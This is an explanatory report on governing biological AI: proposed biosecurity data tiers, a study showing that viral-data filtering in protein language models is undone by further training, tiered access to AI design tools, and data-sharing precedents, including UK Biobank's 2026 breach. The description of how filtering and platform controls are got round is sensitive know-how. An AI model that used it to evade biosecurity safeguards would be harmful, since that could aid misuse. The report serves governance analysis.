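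In a secure research environment, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading it. Staff or software check the results before they leave the environment. English researchers already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. With the most hazardous data, a scientist could train an AI model inside the environment but could not take the weights out. Existing environments weren't built for large training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories can use.

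Some of the other controls need more work. A watermark, or hidden mark, would let officials trace leaked data to its source, but it may not survive editing or laboratory work. Software can flag a user who suddenly downloads far more than usual, perhaps a week before leaving a job, but nobody yet has a good record of normal use for comparison.

The proposal covers only new data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to govern sensitive datasets before they become widely available to AI developers, and public databases already contain many viral sequences that nobody could withdraw. This limit makes the proposal much easier to carry out and spares scientists who rely on those databases. But level 1 would do little at first, since anyone could still use the older sequences. The restrictions could achieve more at levels 3 and 4, where much of the data has to come from experiments that nobody has run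 yet.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and the right to appeal because committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have little chance of appealing a refusal. The rules would also bind private companies, unlike many earlier rules on risky research. If Congress is slow to act, the NIH could impose similar rules itself in the meantime.

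The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, would have qualified in 2026. By mid-September the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026). There was no licensed vaccine, and researchers were combining genetic data with case reports and population movements to guide the response and help test vaccines. Restricting such data could lead to deaths within weeks. But the exemption can't be undone when the outbreak ends, because copies of the data will have spread widely by then.

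### What models lose when developers leave data out

Bloomfield and colleagues base their case partly on two models whose developers withheld viral data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of the training data for one version, which scored noticeably lower on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers trained it on whole genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people). Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. But nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the missing data.

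*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a different model. The team, which included researchers from Britain's AISI and from Oxford, trained ESM-2, a widely used protein model, from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (weights). At each size, they trained one version on the full dataset and others on the same dataset with viral proteins removed.

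One test scored each model on how closely its ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements and left its score on 186 non-viral sets almost unchanged. The filter also had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it.

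Scientists who study other proteins would therefore lose almost nothing. But the filtered model could still do some of the viral work, and most of its loss in performance on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses. For the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss only in that family in this test, and the loss for some other families was close to zero. A developer that looked only at the average might think the model was safer than it was.

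The team also compared a wide filter with a narrow one in a 650-million-parameter model. The wide filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the data. The narrow one removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. The narrow filter reduced the model's performance at the basic task of filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins by nearly two-thirds as much as the wide one did. This supports keeping the restricted levels small, although the wide filter's advantage grew in larger models.

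The team recovered nearly all of the lost performance with modest resources by training the filtered models further on the missing proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". Filtering is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model if the missing data is on a public website, because anyone with the skill can train the model on it.

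That weakness is also an argument for the Biosecurity Data Levels, since nobody can retrain a model on data they can't get. Maiwald and colleagues found it encouraging that their models needed data from a viral family to do well on that family. Two of them, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped to write the Data Levels proposal, so they had a stake in this conclusion. The team trained each version only once, and ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models. They also measured skill at predicting proteins, which nobody knows how to convert into a risk of harm, so the experiment can't supply a containment rate.

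The Data Levels also assume that viruses' genetic sequences alone reveal too little, so the upper levels cover measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will grow or spread. If larger models can do this reliably, the strictest controls will protect data that an attacker doesn't need, while the useful sequences remain public.

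### NTI's framework for design tools

Developers can still decide who gets a tool after they have trained it. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote NTI's plan, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, after consulting more than 30 experts. They sort tools into four risk levels and set access conditions according to how much of the tool a user would receive.

| Risk level | Example | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
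|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Open to all | Open to all |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate user | Open to all |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4, high | Learned from high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory results to confirm its predictions | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

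A tool belongs at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. A full assessment would also consider who might misuse the tool and what else they would need, but few university developers have that expertise.

The conditions for an API are one step looser because the host keeps control of the model. If users download it, the developer has to rely on a licence. Carter and Butchello would let people who download a level 2 tool share it with other legitimate users, but forbid sharing at levels 3 and 4. A licence can't stop someone from copying a file, so they also suggest letting approved users work with the weights on protected computers that block downloads.

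NTI borrowed many of its identity checks from companies that make DNA to order and screen their customers. Those companies check buyers of risky sequences more strictly than NTI would check users at any access level, because they ship physical material, while an AI tool supplies only a design.

### An application from a small university

Suppose a four-person vaccine group at a regional university in Colombia wants access to a level 4 tool. The table shows what it would have to prove, where a genuine applicant might run into trouble, and what else reviewers could accept. The difficulties are invented, but the evidence comes from NTI's list.

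| What the group must show | Usual evidence | Why it might fail | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | University email address | Staff use personal accounts because the university's email is unreliable | A website, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation |
| Identity | Government ID | The checking software doesn't recognise a Colombian card | A phone or video call |
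| A place in the scientific community | Publications or conference talks | The group is new and can't afford to travel | Public information about the university's work, or a reasonable explanation |
| A specific project (for download only) | Grant documents | The university pays for the work from its general budget | Proof of university oversight, or a colleague who knows the plans |

The group might also have to complete a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists.

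A patient reviewer could approve the group, since each missing document has an alternative, but an automated system might reject it because of its email address. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such tests often favour people at rich, established institutions, and one expert they interviewed wanted a person to make the decision for this reason. But a university laboratory that publishes a level 4 tool may have no one available for video calls with applicants, especially after the student who built the tool has left.

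With the API, this group would not have to document a specific project, and it would not need its own powerful computers or a programmer to set up the model. Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted tool can therefore reach more people than a free download. The group might still need the full model to check a published result or adapt the tool to its own data, though some APIs let users adapt the tool this way.

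The same evidence could get a dangerous applicant approved. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that the users had hidden which countries they were in. An identity check might have exposed a false location, but a list of publications would only have confirmed that they were scientists. Asking a colleague about the project is a better test of its purpose, unless the colleague is also involved.

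### Who has adopted tiered access

Several developers had limited their biological tools before either proposal appeared. Anyone can use Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, AlphaFold 3, through a hosted service, but only academic and other non-commercial users may download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and published a smaller version, trained without viral proteins, for academic research. Microsoft worked with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, to offer tiered access to the sensitive data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA order screening.

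Commercial interests explain some of these limits. Teran (2026) reported for NTI in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla don't let outsiders use their latest models at all. Isomorphic attributes much of its drug-design system's improved performance to private data and methods. Withholding the models keeps them from attackers, but a company would want to keep them from competitors even if they posed no danger. It also prevents outsiders from finding out what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is closer to NTI's plan because outside organisations can apply to use it.

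The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning the most ambitious scheme. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine would use AI agents to help with each stage of making a vaccine, from tracking a new pathogen to applying for approval. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, CEPI's biosecurity consultant and access lead, describes access tiers with stricter checks for riskier datasets and tools. Users who need the full range of datasets and tools would sign contracts with CEPI and its partners. The same tiers would protect patient records and companies' confidential data, and a separate AI agent might monitor for suspicious use.

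CEPI had just begun building the engine when Carter and Olsen wrote, so the scheme can't yet show whether tiered access works. It also isn't independent support for NTI's framework, because the consultant, Sarah Carter, was that framework's lead author. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said that decisions about who counts as a trusted user should consider local circumstances, and that the people overseeing them should be representative. CEPI says it will set clear, objective criteria in advance. Clear criteria make favouritism harder, but the Colombian group would need reviewers with some freedom to depart from them.

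### Disagreement about the danger

Critics can reasonably ask what these restrictions are meant to prevent. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, notes that catalogues record which models exist, but little published work measures what an attacker could do with them. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database came with a documented risk assessment. According to Teran, experts also complain that the field keeps producing tests without having decided how much risk is acceptable. A developer that gets a worrying result therefore has no agreed threshold for restricting the model.

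Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the Data Levels proposal, sees the same gap as a reason to adopt the levels. She told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert guidance on which data poses real risks, so some developers guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. A public board could at least make everyone follow the same guess and correct it as evidence comes in. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses that still need testing. Nobody can recall data once it is public, so it makes sense to start with restrictions, provided the board relaxes those that turn out to be pointless.

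Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, call the emphasis on deliberate misuse reactive and want governments to promote the benefits of biological AI too, including by investing in public priorities. Preventing misuse and promoting benefits can compete for funding, but paying for a secure research environment that small laboratories can use would serve both. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* asks for more attention to accidents, especially in poorly funded laboratories and among well-meaning hobbyists. NTI's checks would do little to prevent such accidents because they mostly test who someone is and why they want a tool, so a well-meaning scientist with an unsafe laboratory could pass.

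### What it costs scientists to restrict access

A university scientist who limits access to a model may hurt their own career by doing so. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, states that these committees have only recently begun to credit open software and that most would not see a restricted release as a comparable achievement. Many journals and funders require scientists to share data and tools openly, so a restricted tool can also be harder to publish.

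Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting and to support shared platforms that would check users on behalf of many laboratories. The Colombian group could then complete one application instead of ten. But if the US government ran such a platform, some foreign scientists might stay away. One person they interviewed said that scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves, for fear of losing funding or facing intimidation because of what they study.

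### Tools that are already public

Developers have published the weights of about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database and the training data of 46%. Fifty-eight of the other models are built on ESM-2. In December 2025 the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software. Rules about who may download the next tool won't affect people who already have these. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also raises the possibility that general-purpose AI agents will help users approximate restricted tools from public material.

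NTI's framework doesn't adequately address tools that are already public. The Data Levels partly do, because an old model may need new data before it can do the most dangerous work. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling this data would also make it safer to publish models openly, since fewer people could retrain them for harm. If they are right, restricting a small amount of data could let scientists keep sharing most of their tools. This would appeal to the universities that build most of the tools, but most of the burden would fall on the virologists whose data was restricted.

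*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast interview with Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, mentions that American laboratories produce most of the data that would fall into the higher Data Levels, so an American rule could cover much of it at first. A laboratory in another country could still run the same experiments and post the results. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the plan will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect countries to agree because none would gain from the spread of these abilities. They cite the Human Genome Project as an example of cooperation, although that project persuaded scientists to release data and the Data Levels would require them to withhold some.

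## What older agreements on sharing biological data achieved

Nobody has yet tried the Biosecurity Data Levels, but governments and research institutions have attached conditions to biological samples and data for decades. Some schemes share benefits. For example, a country that supplies a virus may get vaccines or money in return. Others limit use, such as by letting a scientist analyse people's genetic records for an approved study but not pass them on. Negotiators tend to discuss both as "access", and one contract can contain both. Recipients may make every payment they owe under a scheme that doesn't restrict how they use the samples or data.

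### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the laboratory network of the World Health Organization (WHO). It objected that foreign companies could turn its samples into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, national laboratories share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and any company that wants them from the network signs a contract with WHO. The People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, pointed out that the framework doesn't cover seasonal flu or any other pathogen.

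WHO's standard contract binds a recipient to commitments it chooses from a list. A vaccine maker must choose at least two. It can, for example, donate a tenth of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, reserve a tenth for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in poorer countries. Companies that use the network also contribute towards half of its running costs, paying a combined total long set at $28 million a year.

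The companies have mostly paid their contributions. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million collected, more than 100 contracts signed, and about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production secured. The $350 million equals twelve and a half years of contributions at $28 million a year, and the first was due in 2012.

The promised vaccines are harder to judge, because there has been no flu pandemic since the framework began. A contract with a company doesn't bind the government of the country where the company's factory is. India curbed exports of Covid-19 vaccines in 2021 during the worst of its own epidemic, and a government could do the same with flu vaccine that a company had promised to WHO.

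Companies can also get what they need without signing a contract. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2022) includes a 2019 amendment under which some indirect uses of the samples also require a contract. But the contract covers physical material, and a company can now design a vaccine from a genetic sequence posted online. The makers of the first Covid-19 vaccines did this within days, without a sample of the virus.

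The framework places few limits on use. Recipients must handle the viruses safely and may pass them only to others who have signed. The contract has no list of forbidden experiments, so a laboratory that met the safety standards could try to make a flu virus more transmissible without breaching it.

### Payment for genetic sequences

The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty in force since 2014, applies the same idea to plants, animals and microbes in general. A country that has joined can require foreigners to get its consent and agree on terms before they take a sample. Those terms can restrict how the sample is used. For example, a government might allow academic research but require new talks before anyone develops a product, which protects its claim to a share of the profits. It could also add a safety condition, though that is not the treaty's purpose. The United States has not joined.

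The protocol was written for samples, and it works badly for sequences, which anyone can copy from a public database without asking the country where the organism lived. In late 2024, at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, countries agreed on an approach that doesn't require tracing which company used which sequence. Large companies in industries that rely on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into a common Cali Fund.

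Supporters hoped that the Cali Fund might raise as much as $1 billion a year. Its first contribution, in late 2025, was $1,000 from a British start-up. Companies can ignore the request for payment unless their own government makes it compulsory. Flu vaccine makers depend on WHO's network for new virus samples every year, but the Cali Fund has nothing to withhold because the sequences are already public. Companies may also use the sequences in the same ways whether or not they pay.

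### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, but left the exchange of pathogens for vaccines to an annex that they are still negotiating. The agreement can't open for signature until they finish. It aims for manufacturers to make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as donations. That share is nearly twice what WHO has secured for flu vaccines, and it would cover many more diseases.

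In May 2026 the negotiators got another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing from a German political foundation, describes two rival designs, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a laboratory network under WHO. They differ on where samples and data should be held, the conditions for sharing them, and when a user's obligations begin. More than 80 countries, many of them African, have proposed full contract texts. Negotiators disagree on whether to fix those texts in the annex or to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer.

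The September talks ended without consensus, although delegates said positions were converging (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, WHO gave May 2027 as the target date for the annex (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, thinks the basic bargain is weak. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a manufacturer that dislikes the terms can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical. Love would instead attach the obligation to the finished product, since a company can't sell a vaccine until a government authorises it. This avoids the tracing problem, but the governments with the most power over a manufacturer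 are those of its largest markets, and they would be using that power to send doses to other countries.

The annex is meant to make countries share dangerous pathogens and their sequences quickly, while the Data Levels would slow the release of some data about the same pathogens. Identifying database users serves both aims, since it allows the database to bill them and can help investigators find out who downloaded something.

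### GISAID and the limits of a click-through agreement

GISAID, a database that scientists set up in 2008 for flu sequences, requires its users to identify themselves. They agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share the data with anyone who hasn't signed up. These terms reassured scientists who feared that better-funded groups would publish first, and GISAID became the main collection of coronavirus genomes, with more than 15 million. But the sharing ban also made it harder for researchers to publish the full data behind their results. In early 2021, hundreds of scientists called for coronavirus genomes to go into fully open databases.

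The best-known dispute over enforcement came in March 2023. An international group found and downloaded sequences that Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID from the Wuhan market linked to the first Covid-19 cases. Some samples that contained the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs. After the group published an analysis, GISAID said it had broken the terms of use by publishing before the scientists who collected the data, and suspended its members' accounts. The group replied that it had offered to collaborate with those scientists. GISAID restored the members' access within days, but the same organization had written the rules, judged the complaint and controlled the accounts.

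That dispute was about scientific credit. GISAID's terms do little about dangerous research. Someone planning to misuse a sequence could comply with them as long as they credited the laboratory, though registration would leave a record of who they claimed to be.

### How UK Biobank vets researchers

The closest precedents for the Data Levels are schemes that protect data about people. UK Biobank, a British charity, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. It gives researchers the data without names, addresses or health service numbers. After a breach in April 2026, a committee of board members and advisers investigated. Its report (UK Biobank, 2026) is the organisation's own account, but it is unusually frank about what went wrong.

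An institution that wants access to UK Biobank's data must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. UK Biobank checks each researcher's affiliation. The institution then proposes a health project that serves the public interest and signs a non-negotiable contract. It may use the data only for that project and may not sell it or pass it on. It must report every year, publish its findings, and delete any downloaded data when the project ends, normally after three years. UK Biobank compares the resulting papers with the approved proposal and asks for an explanation if they don't match.

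From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers, and those on more than 4,000 projects had done so by mid-2024. By then, UK Biobank had also opened an online platform where researchers could analyse data without downloading it, at first because whole genomes were too large to send out. In 2024 it made the platform compulsory for nearly all new projects and blocked downloads of the original files.

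### What went wrong with the downloads

The contracts relied on institutions to delete the data and confirm that they had. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had expired had not confirmed deletion, compared with about 1,500 that had been allowed to download data before the platform became the default. The 700 figure is the closest the report comes to a count of violations, but some of those institutions may have deleted everything and ignored the reminders. A signed confirmation also doesn't prove that no copy survives. The contract allows UK Biobank to audit institutions, and the committee recommended that it start doing so where the risk is greatest.

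Researchers also leaked data by accident. Many journals require scientists to publish their code, and some scientists posted participants' records along with it on sites such as GitHub. The Guardian reported on these leaks on March 14, 2026, and UK Biobank replied that they were unintentional and that the records did not name anyone. Strangers may have copied the files before UK Biobank could have them removed.

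Other complaints concerned access that UK Biobank had allowed. After press reports about insurance companies using the resource, 31 participants withdrew. Reports about researchers in China led 166 to leave. Compliance checks can't settle these complaints, because the participants objected to who was using their data, and those users may have followed every rule.

### The listings of April 2026

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or summaries that were already public, but three offered participants' records. The seller of one of these claimed that it covered all 500,000 participants.

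UK Biobank traced the listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. One lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account, and another said the same of a temporary employee. The third case is still unexplained, because a screenshot in the listing matched one hospital's project and the dataset matched another's. UK Biobank could not verify what the hospitals said. It believes that nobody bought the data, although a company it had hired to investigate obtained an extract from one of the sellers.

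All three sets of records came out through the secure platform. The platform stopped people from downloading the original files but let them export their results. Nothing checked whether a file of "results" was really a table of individual patients, so the sellers only had to alter the data and export it. medConfidential, a British privacy campaign, had written in March in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank knew this too. It counted its review of researchers' publications as its check on outputs, but it had been designing an automatic check on files since 2025 and had agreed with the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until that check was ready.

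UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings, and the independent expert who advised the committee thought it might never have known about them without the tip-off. Once it saw the listings, it traced them quickly. Each project receives data under coded identifiers that UK Biobank can match to its own records, so a screenshot of a few rows was enough to identify the source. These identifiers work much like the watermarks proposed for the Data Levels, which suggests that the watermarks could be useful against careless thieves. A sample that a second informant sent later could not be tied conclusively to any project.

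UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved, and Alibaba removed the listings. Britain's data regulator began looking into whether anyone outside UK Biobank had committed a crime. On April 23, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and told 28,582 researchers by email. It expected to reopen the platform in early May. By October 22 it had passed an outside security check but was still waiting for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a December 16 meeting, refers to a staged reopening.

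A few people's misconduct therefore delayed thousands of researchers by at least six months. Some told UK Biobank that they were missing thesis deadlines or falling behind on funded projects. By May 22, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were leaving, perhaps because the others were more forgiving or knew less about the misconduct.

### Contracts and platforms compared

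| | Contract, then download | Platform without output checks | Platform with output checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank's use of it | Main method, 2012 to 2024 | Default from 2024 to April 2026 | Planned |
| What stops copying | The recipient's promise | A block on original files, and a promise about results | Review of every file that leaves |
| Known failures | Unconfirmed deletions, records posted with code | Altered records exported and offered for sale | No record yet |
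| Response to a breach | Ban the institution and ask it to delete | Close one account, or all of them | The same |

A contract has some force because most universities want to keep their access, and a ban on a whole hospital gives its managers a reason to supervise their staff. But the two people the hospitals identified were not registered researchers and had probably never read the terms. A ban also doesn't recover data that has already been downloaded. One of the banned hospitals had downloaded data in earlier years, and UK Biobank had to take its word that the files were gone.

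The platform let UK Biobank cut off every user in a day, which no contract could have done. It also prevents the GitHub accidents as long as the code and the records stay in separate places. But without a check on what users took out, it still relied on their promises, as the contract did.

UK Biobank estimated that reviewing every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Its first idea after the breach was a cheaper one, a strict limit on the size of files that researchers could take out, DW reported. But file size is a poor guide to whether a file contains data on individual participants. A table with an identifier and one diagnosis code for each of 500,000 people, at about 15 characters a row, is only 7.5 megabytes. A legitimate file that lists how millions of genetic variants relate to a disease can be many times larger.

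*UKB-RAP*, a message from UK Biobank's chief executive (Collins, 2026), sets out a stricter plan for reopening. At first, researchers will be unable to take out any results. Staff will then check a limited number by hand, and an automatic system should take over in early 2027. Only institutions that have confirmed the deletion of data from finished projects will regain access. The platform thus lets UK Biobank enforce its old contracts against institutions that want to return, but those that have what they need and no further plans can still ignore the reminders.

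### Controlled access at the NIH

The NIH has run a similar system for genetic data since 2007. A researcher and their institution apply together, and a committee of NIH staff checks that the study fits what the participants consented to. If people gave DNA for cancer research only, the committee should refuse a study of something else. Users must renew their approval every year and report any breach within 24 hours. They may not try to identify participants or share the files with unapproved people. The NIH can suspend or end their access if they break the rules. Many users still download the files to their own institution's computers, so the scheme relies on contracts, much as UK Biobank's did before 2024.

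A committee that controls access to data can judge only the purpose that an applicant describes. A professor at Cleveland State University used controlled genetic data from American children in a 2019 paper on ancestry and intelligence. The NIH concluded that this went beyond what it had approved and cut off the professor's access, and the university dismissed him in 2022. These heavy penalties may have deterred others, but by then the paper had been public for years.

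In April 2025 the NIH banned institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from receiving controlled data, with no terms they could accept to gain access. UK Biobank had taken the opposite approach, holding a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to encourage Chinese researchers to apply. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had reportedly raised concerns about their access before the breach, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026). The breach gives some support to the NIH's caution, but any user in any country could have exploited the weakness that the sellers used, and the two people who reported suspicious offers were apparently Chinese researchers.

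### When the result is a trained model

Both schemes assume that data comes in files, which someone can count, trace and delete. Under a 2025 NIH notice, approved researchers may train a generative AI model on controlled genetic data as part of their project. They may not share the model or its weights with people who lack approval, or keep it after the project ends, because a model can memorise some of its training data and later reproduce it. UK Biobank's committee likewise saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model into revealing participants' records.

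UK Biobank requires researchers to delete data but to publish their results and return them for others to use. These rules are hard to apply to a trained model, which is a result but may also contain data. Treating the model as data would prevent other scientists from checking or building on the work, while treating it as a result could release any records it contains.

A reviewer also cannot look through a model for patients as they could with a table. A small model with 100 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, more than 25 times the size of the diagnosis table above. Reviewers usually test a model indirectly, by checking whether it predicts its training records noticeably better than similar records it was not trained on, or by giving it part of a record and asking for the rest. A model that fails the test is unsafe to release, but one that passes may still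 reveal patient data through a technique that nobody has tried.

The committee mentions a more reliable method, differential privacy, in which developers add random noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one person's record. The model then can't reveal much about an individual, but the noise also makes it less accurate, especially about rare diseases, where a few patients supply most of the information.

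Schemes for sharing medical data can hope to separate the dangerous part of a dataset from the useful part, because the danger comes from individual records while the scientific value is in general patterns. But in data on dangerous viruses, the general patterns are themselves hazardous. A model could learn which kinds of mutation help a virus spread without memorising any measurement, and differential privacy would leave most of that knowledge intact. The output check that UK Biobank is building would let the same finding through as an ordinary summary. A secure environment for virus data therefore needs reviewers who understand what someone could do with a result, and they would have to examine a model's answers as well as keep its weights from being taken out.
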